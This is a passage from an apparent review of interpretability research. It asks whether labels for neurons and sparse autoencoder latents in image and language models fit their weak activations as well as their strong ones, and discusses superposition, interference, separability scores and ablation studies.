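The slices of a real unit are not independent, and La Rosa and colleagues also compared labels between slices. Still, the calculation shows that 85% is compatible with weak slices that are no more mixed than the top one. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that the judgements are subjective and that the numbers are only indicative.

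A unit can also respond to unrelated concepts at its peak. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) groups the image patches that most strongly activate each channel of an image model. One channel's top patches split about evenly between two visually distinct groups. Among channels whose top patches can be separated into groups, the vast majority are best described by two or three. So a label may need more than one part even if it is based only on top examples.

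### Looser versions of the same concept

La Rosa and colleagues also found many units whose labels become more specific as activations rise, which they call progressive specialization. These units respond to general things such as buildings and sky in low slices, and to more complex objects in higher ones. One unit, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts from one slice to the next.

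Part of this pattern depends on location. Weak activations often surround the object where the strong ones occur. A unit in a late layer receives information from a wide area around each location, so a weak activation on a patch of sky may be a response to the tower next to it. The formula for the weak slice would then contain "sky" even if the unit does not respond to skies without towers. Labels for image regions are a poor guide in such cases because they describe only what is at the location.

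Oikarinen and Weng's Neuron 140 is a simpler case. It responds mostly to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different activation levels. "Bird" is a good label for the whole range, and a label naming only the birds that activate it most would be too narrow. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron, which responds weakly to other voyages, seems to follow the same pattern.

On the 0-to-3 scale used by Templeton and colleagues, middling scores can identify looser versions of a concept, but a score of 0 can't distinguish an unrelated second concept from no concept. A text about sailing scores 0 for "violins" whether it is one of hundreds about sailing or the only one. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the texts that score 0 with each other. La Rosa and colleagues do something similar by searching for a new label in each slice without reference to the label at the top.

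### Ranges with no discernible concept

A search for the best formula always returns a formula, so finding one isn't evidence that a slice responds to a concept. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that the lowest slices of many units had similar labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey". To check whether weak activations were responses to colours, they ran the same search on untrained networks, whose units have not learned any concepts, and every slice got labels of this kind. They concluded that the search returns these labels by default when activations are random, and called slices with such labels unspecialized.

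They then counted unspecialized slices in 128 units from each of two trained networks:

| Network | Lowest slice | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, with a ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161, without a ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

Without a ReLU, activations can be negative, and the values near zero fall in the middle slice instead of the lowest one. The unspecialized slices also shift to the middle, so a slice is unspecialized because it is close to zero, not because it is at the bottom of the range. The most negative activations in DenseNet161 usually have a recognisable concept, which fits the evidence that a neuron's positive and negative extremes can each have their own label.

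The default labels score highest because the colours they name have a high base rate. La Rosa and colleagues report two measures that correspond to specificity and sensitivity within a slice. In ResNet18, average specificity is 54% in the lowest slice and 22% in the highest, and average sensitivity is 34% in the lowest and 18% in the highest. Nearly every image has some black, blue or grey in it, so a formula made of these colours fits a large share of any set of activations. A score for a weak slice is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what score the same method gives to a unit with no concept.

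Of the studies described here, La Rosa and colleagues' is the best at identifying ranges with no discernible concept, because it includes untrained networks. But a slice could respond to something that the dataset's annotators never labeled, and the search would still return a default label. The 85% figure is also hard to interpret. Almost every unit in ResNet18 has an unspecialized slice, so the figure depends on whether the inspectors counted that slice's colours as unrelated to the other labels.

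*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison in language models. Its method, PRISM, gives each unit five labels. It collects 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the unit's activations, represents the meaning of each excerpt as a list of numbers, and sorts the excerpts into five clusters with k-means. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then labels each cluster from the 20 excerpts in it that activate the unit most.

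To score a label, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit it. The score, known as AUC, is the probability that one of these texts excites the unit more than a random text does, so an uninformative label should score 0.5. Kopf and colleagues repeated the procedure on lower parts of the range for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL. As a control, they also scored labels that they had taken at random from other neurons:

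| Where the labels came from | Best of five labels | Average of five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of the neuron's activations | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Top quarter | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Second-lowest quarter | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Labels from the bottom quarter did hardly better than labels belonging to other neurons, but this doesn't show that the weakest activations have no concept. The test measures whether new texts matching a label produce high activations. If a neuron's lowest activations really do respond to sailing, new texts about sailing should excite the neuron less than most random texts do, and the correct label should score below 0.5. A fair test would measure whether the new texts produce activations in the bottom quarter.

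### Do concepts have separate bands?

If each concept reliably produced activations in its own part of the range, we could label each part separately and remove one concept from a neuron without affecting the others. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue that neurons in language models come close to separating concepts this way. They start with texts of known categories, such as news stories about world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology, and record each neuron's activations for each category.

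Their "neurons" are coordinates of the vector passed between layers, mostly near the end of the network, not MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues' point about rotation applies to these coordinates, so there is less reason to expect a single coordinate to stand for something than a single MLP neuron.

Within each category, the activations of nearly all these neurons follow a roughly bell-shaped curve. In Llama-3.2-3B, between 91% and almost 100% of neurons, depending on the dataset, were within 10 percentage points of a normal distribution. The bell shape isn't strong evidence of a concept, because a sum of many small contributions tends to be bell-shaped for any category of text. The distance between the curves for different categories matters more.

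Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between the curves as limited, but their own measurements vary widely. For each neuron and each pair of categories, they estimated how much the two curves overlap:

| Model and dataset | Pairs with under 25% overlap | Pairs with over 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 14 kinds of encyclopedia article | 86% | 4% |
| GPT-2, news | 23% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 18% | 28% |
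| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | 4% | 42% |

"Limited overlap" fits the first row well but the last row poorly. The paper acknowledges that the remaining overlap prevents its method from fully separating the concepts in a neuron.

They tested the bands by intervening on them. With $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ as the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations on category $c$, the band for that category is

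$$[\mu_c - 2.5\,\sigma_c,\ \mu_c + 2.5\,\sigma_c]$$

The band covers almost 99% of a normal distribution. To remove the category, the researchers set a neuron's activation to zero only when it fell inside the band. They compared this with setting the whole neuron to zero, using the 50% of neurons in GPT-2, or 30% in Llama, with the strongest average response to the category.

In GPT-2, zeroing bands of activation to remove one kind of encyclopedia article reduced accuracy on that kind by 78 percentage points and on the other kinds by 1.5 points. Zeroing whole neurons reduced accuracy by 81 and 15 points. In Llama, both methods removed the target kind almost completely, but accuracy on the other kinds fell by 66 points with bands and 91 with whole neurons. Zeroing bands did less damage to the other kinds in both models, though in Llama they still lost most of their accuracy. Some of the benefit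 may come simply from zeroing fewer activations.

A neuron with well-separated bands may still respond to only one concept. Thermometer readings from January and July overlap little, though a thermometer responds only to temperature. In one Llama neuron studied by Haider and colleagues, texts near the middle of the science and technology band are about chips and processors, those near its upper edge also involve business, and those near its lower edge involve sports or world affairs. The neuron might respond to each topic separately, or to one graded property that is more common in some topics than in others.

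### Measuring separation

Three of the same researchers helped to turn this idea into a score. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use it to compare SAEs with the models on which they were trained. For each of $k$ concepts, let $p_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activations on inputs with concept $i$. The score builds on the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

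$$\text{JSD} = H\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a distribution in bits, a measure of how spread out it is. If all the distributions are the same, averaging them changes nothing and the JSD is zero. The less they overlap, the more spread out their average is compared with each one alone. The unit's separability score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\text{JSD}}{\log_2 k}}$$

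It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and a layer's score is the average over its units.

Suppose a unit can only be on or off. If it is on for 90% of sports stories and 10% of business stories, $D$ is 0.73. If it is on for 50% of sports stories and 10% of business stories, $D$ is 0.38.

On news stories, the units of the language model Gemma-2-2B had an average score of 0.37. SAEs scored higher, especially wide and sparse ones. Those with about 16,000 latents scored 0.57 at an L0 of 285 and 0.65 at an L0 of 116, and one with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93 scored 0.71. SAEs also scored higher than their base models on the other four datasets, and for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

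These scores don't show that SAE latents have higher specificity. A unit that always outputs 3 on sports and 5 on business has a separability of 1, but if the two topics were equally common, the label "business" would be wrong for half its firings. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this consequence, and suggest that a unit with clearly separate responses to several concepts may still count as monosemantic. That use of the word differs from the meaning "responds to one concept".

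Any unit whose activations all belong to one concept also gets a score of 1. A latent that fires on only three stories, all about sports, therefore gets a perfect score, even if it would also fire on business stories in a larger sample. Wide, sparse SAEs probably have more latents that fire this rarely, so this scoring rule could account for some of those SAEs' advantage.

The separability score predicts how precisely one can remove a concept. Fereidouni and colleagues multiply each activation by $1 - P(c \mid a)$, where $P(c \mid a)$ is the probability that an activation of $a$ came from the target category. This shrinks an activation almost to zero if it is typical only of that category, and less if several categories share it. On news stories, accuracy on the target fell by 35 points more than accuracy on the other categories in the base model, and by 60 points more in the widest and sparsest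 SAE. Across models, SAEs and datasets, the separability score correlated at 0.77 with this difference, averaged over four methods that suppress only part of a unit's activity.

Neither this study nor Haider and colleagues' can distinguish the three patterns, because every text belongs to one of a few fixed categories. A range with no discernible concept would still contain a mixture of sports, business and so on. A single category per text can also hide a second topic. Fereidouni and colleagues describe a business story about Microsoft and Dell winning an Air Force contract for software. In three units that separate the categories well, the story's activation lies within the business band but is shifted towards science and technology. Five other stories with two topics behaved similarly. Some activations between two bands may therefore come from texts that contain both concepts.

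### What it costs to use several labels

Computing time is the easiest cost to measure, though the times below come from different hardware:

| Method | Labels for one unit | Activations covered | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Rosa and colleagues | Five formulas of three concepts | All nonzero ones | Under 2 minutes |
| Oikarinen and Weng | Up to ten weighted concepts | All | About 4 seconds |
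| PRISM | Five descriptions | Top 1% | About 9 minutes, plus 3 to score them |

An exhaustive formula search took over an hour per unit, so La Rosa and colleagues estimate each formula's IoU from the sizes and outlines of the labeled regions, and compute it exactly only for formulas that might have the highest IoU. In a test on the top of the activation range, this reduced the exact computations per unit from about 40,000 to 129.

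PRISM does not need a fixed list of concepts, but it would be slow to use on a whole model. At nine minutes per neuron, one GPU would take almost eight years to label the 458,752 neurons that Choi and colleagues described. Oikarinen and Weng's method takes four seconds per neuron and would finish in about three weeks, but it was built for images and needs a list of candidate concepts.

More labels also mean more chances for one of them to score well by luck. Kopf and colleagues compare their five labels per neuron with a single label from an older method, which scores 0.64 on GPT-2 XL. The best of the five scores 0.85, but their average is 0.65, about the same as the older method. Picking the best of five raises the score even when the labels are random, from 0.52 on average to 0.65. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with the 0.65 for the best random label. That gap is still large, so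 at least one of the five labels usually captures something real about the neuron. For latents from an SAE on Gemma 2, however, even the best of the five labels scored slightly below a single label from another method.

A reader who receives five labels without their scores can't tell which to trust. Unreliable labels also complicate PRISM's measure of polysemanticity, which is based on how similar in meaning a unit's five labels are. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the labels for one neuron were often hardly more alike than labels drawn at random from different neurons. The model's neurons may respond to many unrelated concepts, or the labels may be wrong. The average label in that model scored only 0.52, and five wrong labels would also have little in common.

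Adding alternatives to a label can improve its specificity without improving understanding of the unit. If "violins" becomes "violins or sailing", every firing that fitted before still fits, and some new ones do too, so specificity can't fall. A label with enough alternatives, such as "black OR blue OR grey", fits almost any firing.

A label that assigns each concept to a level of activation is easier to test. For example, "violins above 5, sailing below 2" predicts that text about sailing will activate the unit, but only weakly. Oikarinen and Weng's weights give predictions of this kind, so the predictions can be checked against a neuron's activations on every image.

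## Why are weak activations more mixed than strong ones?

In most of the studies described so far, labels fit strong activations better than weak ones. The Arabic latent is typical: nearly all of its strongest firings are on Arabic text, but most of its weakest are not. Bricken and colleagues give three hypotheses for the lower part of its range:

- The proxy makes mistakes. It rejects spaces, punctuation and line breaks in Arabic text, so some correct firings look like errors.
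- The model is imperfect but calibrated. If activation is proportional to the model's confidence that the text is Arabic, then some weak activations should be wrong. This model has only one layer, and it often has to recognise a character from half of its code.
- The SAE is imperfect. If the model uses more concepts than the SAE has latents, the leftover concepts may appear as weak activations of many latents.

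The leftover concepts in the last hypothesis are a case of interference, which affects neurons as well as latents.

### How interference works

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than $n$ concepts has to let some directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks. When concepts were rare enough, one network stored five of them in two dimensions by arranging their directions as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If one concept is present at a strength of 1, a unit that reads a neighbouring direction receives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, even though its own concept is absent. Units for the two concepts on the far side receive cos 144° ≈ −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) accordingly treats positive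 overlaps as the harmful kind.

For a unit that reads the direction of concept $C$, the activation is

$$a = \text{ReLU}\Big(x_C + \sum_{j} x_j\,(d_j \cdot d_C) + b\Big)$$

Here $x_C$ is the strength of the unit's own concept, $x_j$ is the strength of another concept $j$, the $d$ terms are their directions, each of length 1, and $b$ is a learned offset. The sum is the interference. Most of its terms are zero on any given token because most concepts are absent.

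### A unit with forty overlapping concepts

Suppose that a unit's concept occurs on 0.1% of tokens and always adds 1.0 to its activation. Forty other concepts overlap with it slightly. Each occurs on 0.5% of tokens, independently of the others, and adds 0.2. There is no offset. The number $K$ of these forty concepts present on a token has a binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{40}{k}\, 0.005^k\; 0.995^{40-k}$$

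This gives 81.8% for $k = 0$, 16.4% for $k = 1$, 1.6% for $k = 2$, 0.10% for $k = 3$, 0.005% for $k = 4$ and 0.0002% for $k = 5$. In a million tokens, 1,000 contain the unit's concept and 999,000 do not. Multiplying each group by these probabilities gives the number of firings at each level:

| Activation | Firings without the concept | Firings with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 164,322 | 0 |
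| 0.4 | 16,102 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1,025 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 818 |
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 182 |

The unit's specificity therefore depends almost entirely on the threshold:

$$\text{all firings: } \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 181{,}499} \approx 0.5\%$$

$$\text{above } 0.5\text{: } \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 1{,}075} \approx 48\%$$

$$\text{at least } 1.0\text{: } \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 2} \approx 99.8\%$$

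The low bins fill with other concepts because each of the forty others is five times as common as the unit's own concept, and together they occur 200 times as often. But one of them alone can only raise the unit's activation to 0.2. Reaching 1.0 without the unit's own concept takes five of them at once, and each additional concept makes the coincidence at least ten times rarer.

A person who labelled 20 random firings at 0.2 would see about 16 different concepts and probably conclude that the weak activations follow no pattern. Interference can therefore leave a range with no discernible concept, even though every firing in it has a definite cause. If one common concept overlapped much more than the rest, the unit would seem to respond to a second, unrelated concept in that range.

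The calculation is less realistic at high activations. It assumes that the unit's concept always adds exactly 1.0, so raising the threshold to 1.0 doesn't reduce sensitivity. A real unit's response to its concept varies between occurrences, so some occurrences fall in the low bins and specificity rises gradually.

### When concepts occur together

The result also depends heavily on the forty concepts being independent. The table below keeps their base rates and overlaps the same but changes how often they occur together:

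| The forty other concepts | Specificity, all firings | Above 0.5 | At least 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never occur together | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Occur independently | 0.5% | 48% | 99.8% |
| Form eight groups of five that always occur together | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Some real concepts are close to the first row. Bricken and colleagues note that languages are essentially mutually exclusive, which makes them natural candidates for overlapping directions. Gurnee and colleagues say the same of two-word phrases, because a token can complete only one at a time.

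*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that interference behaves like noise if concepts are rare and weakly correlated, but that a network can arrange the directions of correlated concepts so that interference reinforces the signal. For example, a violin unit might receive 0.2 from "orchestra" because texts about orchestras often mention violins. Its weak activations would then make its concept seem broader than violins. So a weak activation on a related concept doesn't rule out interference.

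### How networks cope with interference

One reason training might produce a unit whose firings are mostly wrong is that the network can remove much of the interference before it does any harm. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that a negative offset suppresses small amounts of unwanted activation. With $b = -0.5$, the invented unit would no longer fire when only one or two of the other concepts are present, and its specificity over all firings would rise from 0.5% to 48%, but its response to its own concept would fall from 1.0 to 0.5.

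Networks can also reduce interference by shrinking their outputs. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) examines a small network with 100 input features, each present 2% of the time. An active feature's signal leaks through shared neurons into the outputs for inactive features. The trained network makes every active output slightly too small, which reduces the leak into the inactive outputs, which are far more numerous.

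A third answer is that later layers can combine several units. Gurnee and colleagues found that each of the "social security" neurons mentioned earlier is a poor detector on its own, but the sum of three of them separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This works because the neurons share few of the other phrases they respond to. Suppose we had three copies of the invented unit, each with its own set of forty other concepts. The unit's concept would bring the sum to 3.0, while the other concepts would bring it to half that level only if at least eight of the 120 were present at once. At that threshold, specificity would be 99.98%, compared with 48% for one unit at half its normal response.

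They also derived a sign of superposition in a network's weights. Neurons that pick out phrases in this way should have large input weights and large negative offsets. They measured both across all layers and models in the study, and the early layers, where they had found the phrase neurons, stood out as predicted. This is good evidence that language models use overlapping directions for phrases, but weaker evidence about units in later layers or any particular weak activation.

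Many of these phrase neurons don't represent any single concept. One in Pythia 70M responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and a wide variety of other phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A label based on those 20 examples would be accurate for the neuron's strongest activations but useless for its weaker ones.

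Researchers disagree about how much superposition explains polysemantic neurons, but a unit can be mixed without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common concepts that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on one concept, the network has to guess among the other three whenever the neuron is off, and its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on two, the network always guesses between two, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. However, this neuron responds equally to both concepts, so the example doesn't explain why a unit would be more mixed at weak activations.

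### Weak activations as graded evidence

Perhaps weak activations aren't noise at all. A weak firing of a violin unit could mean "perhaps a violin" or "something like a violin".

A language model that reads from left to right can't yet tell from the sentence "She picked up her bow" whether the bow belongs to a violinist or an archer, so an intermediate activation of a unit labeled "violin" would be reasonable. If the next sentence mentions arrows, a judge who sees the whole text will count that activation as an error. The unit's specificity is then low partly because the judge has information that the model lacked, as Bricken and colleagues' hypothesis of an imperfect but calibrated model predicts.

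A cello, by contrast, is clearly not a violin, so if the unit fires weakly on cellos, the likely reason is that they resemble violins. The curve neuron described earlier is the clearest example of weak firing due to resemblance, because its activation falls as an image departs from the neuron's preferred curve. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's weak firings on other bridges may be another.

Base rates also affect how mixed weak activations are. Even the Arabic latent's weakest firings multiply the odds that the text is Arabic by about 256. If a latent for a concept with a base rate of one in a million had equally informative weak firings, only 0.026% of them would be on the concept, even though they would be strong evidence for it.

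Specificity that rises with activation fits this account and interference equally well, and so do many individual examples. For instance, Bricken and colleagues' Hebrew latent fires weakly on other languages with non-Latin scripts. That could be because the model represents those scripts as similar to Hebrew, or because it uses overlapping directions for languages that rarely occur together.

### What the SAE might add

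An SAE can introduce interference of its own. If a concept has no dedicated latent, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by weakly activating several other latents.

The number of missing concepts could be very large. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah notes that a 13-million-latent SAE had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah assumes at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many concepts as the SAE had found. This estimate is speculative. The missing concepts would each be rare, but rare concepts can fill the low bins if there are enough of them. If we replaced the invented unit's forty concepts with 4,000 that are each a hundred times rarer, the number of firings at each level would hardly change.

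### SoLU and the LayerNorm problem

An attempt to build a language model with cleaner neurons shows how the top of the range can improve while other concepts remain lower down. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives the largest numbers most of the total. Multiplying each number by its share preserves a large value on a single neuron but shrinks a pattern spread over many. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The researchers hoped this would encourage the model to give each concept its own neuron.

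SoLU alone made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard spread, recovered the lost performance. To compare neurons, evaluators looked at the text that most strongly activated each one, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. By this measure, SoLU with LayerNorm raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

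However, Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that LayerNorm had partly undone the effect of SoLU. A small example with four neurons shows how this could happen:

| Values entering SoLU | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

After SoLU, the largest value in the first row is about ten times the largest in the second, but after LayerNorm it is less than twice as large. The evaluators looked at activations before LayerNorm, while the rest of the network receives them afterwards. A concept spread over several neurons could therefore seem negligible to the evaluators but still affect the model considerably.

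To check, the researchers collected examples from across the activation range. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Unrelated text was much more common among weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the researchers thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact of the sorting method.

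Elhage and colleagues regard the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because it came when the model could again spread concepts over several neurons. LayerNorm may also have helped for other reasons, as they had originally added it to improve training. They later noted in the paper that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their top examples. They had hoped that neurons that respond to one concept at their strongest activations would tend to respond to one concept overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least when researchers optimise a model for clean strong activations.

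### Telling the explanations apart

An activation density plot can't identify the cause of mixed weak activations, because all of these explanations predict lower specificity on the left. Other tests could separate them:

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Combine several concepts that each activate the unit weakly | The unit fires strongly without its own concept |
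| "Perhaps the concept" | Add earlier text that settles an ambiguous case | The activation becomes strong or disappears |
| "Something like the concept" | Rank unambiguous inputs by their resemblance to the concept | The activation follows the ranking |
| Errors by the proxy or judge | Check the apparent mistakes by hand | Many of the firings are on the concept after all |
| Errors of the SAE | Train another SAE on the same model | The matching latent has different weak firings |

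More than one explanation can be right for the same unit. The test for interference resembles an adversarial attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) observes that an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data. In the data for the invented unit, five of the other concepts occur together on only about two tokens in a million, but a researcher could construct as many such inputs as needed.

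Proxy errors account for most of the DNA latent's apparent mistakes, but they explain the Arabic latent's less convincingly. The matching latent from Bricken and colleagues' second model and SAE was more specific at weak activations, even though the proxy was the same. Unless the second latent fires less on shared punctuation, some of the first latent's errors at weak activations must come from the model or the SAE. We can't tell which, because both changed.

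In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) provide the most direct evidence on graded activations. They trained SAEs on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and tested whether a judge could spot the odd one out among five pieces of text. Four activated a latent at strengths from the same tenth of its activations, and the fifth did not activate it. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable latents it stayed above 75%.

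This is hard to reconcile with weak activations coming only from dozens of unrelated concepts. Four random firings of the invented unit at 0.2 would involve four different concepts 86% of the time, leaving the judge with no common theme. However, the judges could have used another clue. The test highlighted the tokens that activated the latent in four of the examples but random tokens in the odd one out, and those might look arbitrary even to a judge who couldn't tell what the other four had in common.

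Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that all five texts activated the latent, but one did so at a different level. A language model found the weakest example among four of the strongest 51% of the time, but found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These results don't fit a latent that responds to one concept that is either present or absent, because the levels would then be indistinguishable. They also don't fit a latent that measures the degree of something, because distant levels would then be easy to tell apart, and a strong example among weak ones would be as easy to find as the reverse.

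They conclude that most of the latents can't be both on-or-off and monosemantic, and find no clear evidence of latents that measure a degree perfectly. The lopsided result would make sense if some weak firings were on the latent's concept and others on unrelated things. An unrelated weak example stands out among four strong ones, but a strong example among weak ones resembles those that share its concept, so the judge picks one of the unrelated weak examples instead. Interference could produce such a mixture, and so could the model's uncertainty about whether the concept is present.

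These SAEs also keep only the 32 largest latent activations on each token and set the rest to zero. Both tests may therefore have excluded much of the weakest activity, where interference should be most common.

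## How much do weak activations matter?

A unit can activate weakly on many unrelated things with little harm to the model. If these weak activations barely affect the model's output, a label that fits only the strong activations still describes most of what the unit does. But weak activations can also determine whether a neuron counts as monosemantic, because many neurons seem to represent a single concept if you look only at their strong activations. Researchers argued about both points in October and November 2026, after Cammarata's essay reported that most neurons in modern language models are understandable.

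### Why strong activations should matter more

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. An MLP neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding to this stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the addition as the neuron's activation times a fixed vector. At an activation of 8, the neuron therefore adds eight times the vector it adds at an activation of 1.

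In a one-layer model, only a rescaling and one more set of fixed weights separate this addition from the output. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the neuron's contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

$$\Delta \ell_t = \frac{a\,(v \cdot u_t)}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $v$ is the neuron's fixed vector, $u_t$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of token $t$, and $\sigma$ comes from the rescaling, which a single neuron hardly changes. A larger activation has a larger effect on the prediction, so a label's accuracy matters most for strong activations. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made this kind of argument for the latents in their one-layer model.

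Suppose a unit adds 0.3 to the logit of an Arabic token for each point of activation. At an activation of 8, it adds 2.4, which multiplies the odds of that token by 11. At an activation of 1, it multiplies them by only 1.35.

The difference is even larger if we look at the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. When a model's probabilities are well calibrated, a small change to its logits raises the expected loss by about

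$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(\Delta \ell_t)$$

where the variance weights each possible next token by its probability. Since $\Delta \ell_t$ is proportional to the activation, the rise in loss is proportional to its square. Removing an activation of 1 costs about a sixty-fourth as much as removing an activation of 8, as long as both changes are small.

For the invented unit from earlier sections, which fires 7,000 times in a million tokens, the choice of weighting makes a large difference to how well the label seems to fit:

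| How much each firing counts | Share of the total that comes from the labeled concept |
|---|---|
| All firings count equally | 10% |
| In proportion to activation | 25% |
| In proportion to the square of activation | 47% |
| Equally above 5, and not at all below | 83% |

If we square the activations, the weakest bin's 5,600 firings supply only about 17% of the total, although they are 80% of all firings. More than half of this unit's effect would still come from tokens that don't fit its label.

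The argument is weaker for deep models because what a neuron adds passes through later layers, which can amplify or cancel it. Suppose a neuron in a later layer fires only when its input exceeds 0.5. A contribution of 0.1 switches it on if other units already supply 0.45, but a contribution of 0.4 has no effect on it if they supply nothing. A weak activation can therefore matter more than a strong one, depending on what other units supply. Strong activations probably still matter more on average, because much of the residual stream passes straight through to the output, but the structure of a deep model doesn't guarantee it.

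### Many small contributions can add up

Even in a one-layer model, the argument applies to one activation at a time, and there are far more weak activations than strong ones. Suppose that 320 neurons each change the logit of some token by 0.01, and another 3,776 each change it by only 0.001. The totals depend on whether the changes have the same sign:

| Signs of the changes | Total from the 320 strong neurons | Total from the 3,776 weak neurons |
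|---|---|---|
| All the same | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Random | About 0.18 | About 0.06 |

The weak contributions mostly cancel if they are noise, so the strong neurons dominate, but weak contributions that all push in the same direction outweigh the strong neurons.

Training could well produce the second case. If a network spreads a concept thinly over many neurons, as Elhage and colleagues came to suspect their SoLU models do, it would have many weak activations that all push the output in the same direction. Removing them one by one would have almost no effect each time, which might suggest that none of them mattered, so a convincing test has to remove them all at once.

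### Removing the weak activations from a whole model

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire removed weak activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts language model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In every layer, for every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

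This is good evidence that the weak activations together have little effect in this model, at least on ordinary text. The test covers their combined effect, including any effect on later layers. If much of the model's knowledge were stored in patterns of weak activation across thousands of neurons, removing those patterns should have done far more damage.

A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. For a model with a loss of 2.0, the rise would be 0.058. If it were spread evenly across tokens, the correct next token would become about 6% less likely each time. But the same average rise would result if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the correct token became 330 times less likely on the remaining 1%.

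Reasoning may be one of the areas where the damage is worse. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which occur when both factors of a neuron's product, $\text{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)$ and $w_2 \cdot z$, are negative. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so these activations tend to be weak, and a ranking by strength will usually discard them. They help restore reasoning, which suggests that some weak activations have more effect than their size would indicate.

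### "Weak" has two meanings here

Tigges and colleagues' ranking compares different neurons on the same token, while an activation density plot compares one neuron's activations across many tokens. If a neuron's activations go up to 30, an activation of 3 is near the left of its density plot. But on a token where most other neurons in the layer activate weakly, that activation might still be among the 320 strongest, and the ablation would then keep it.

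They also report that individual neurons exert most of their downstream influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. Those ranges exclude about 94% of a neuron's activations, but they can include every firing of a unit that seldom fires, so the result is not a strong reason to ignore weak activations. The invented unit is silent on 99.3% of tokens, so its 97th percentile is zero. All of its 7,000 firings are above that, including the 5,600 weakest, of which only 2.5% fit the label.

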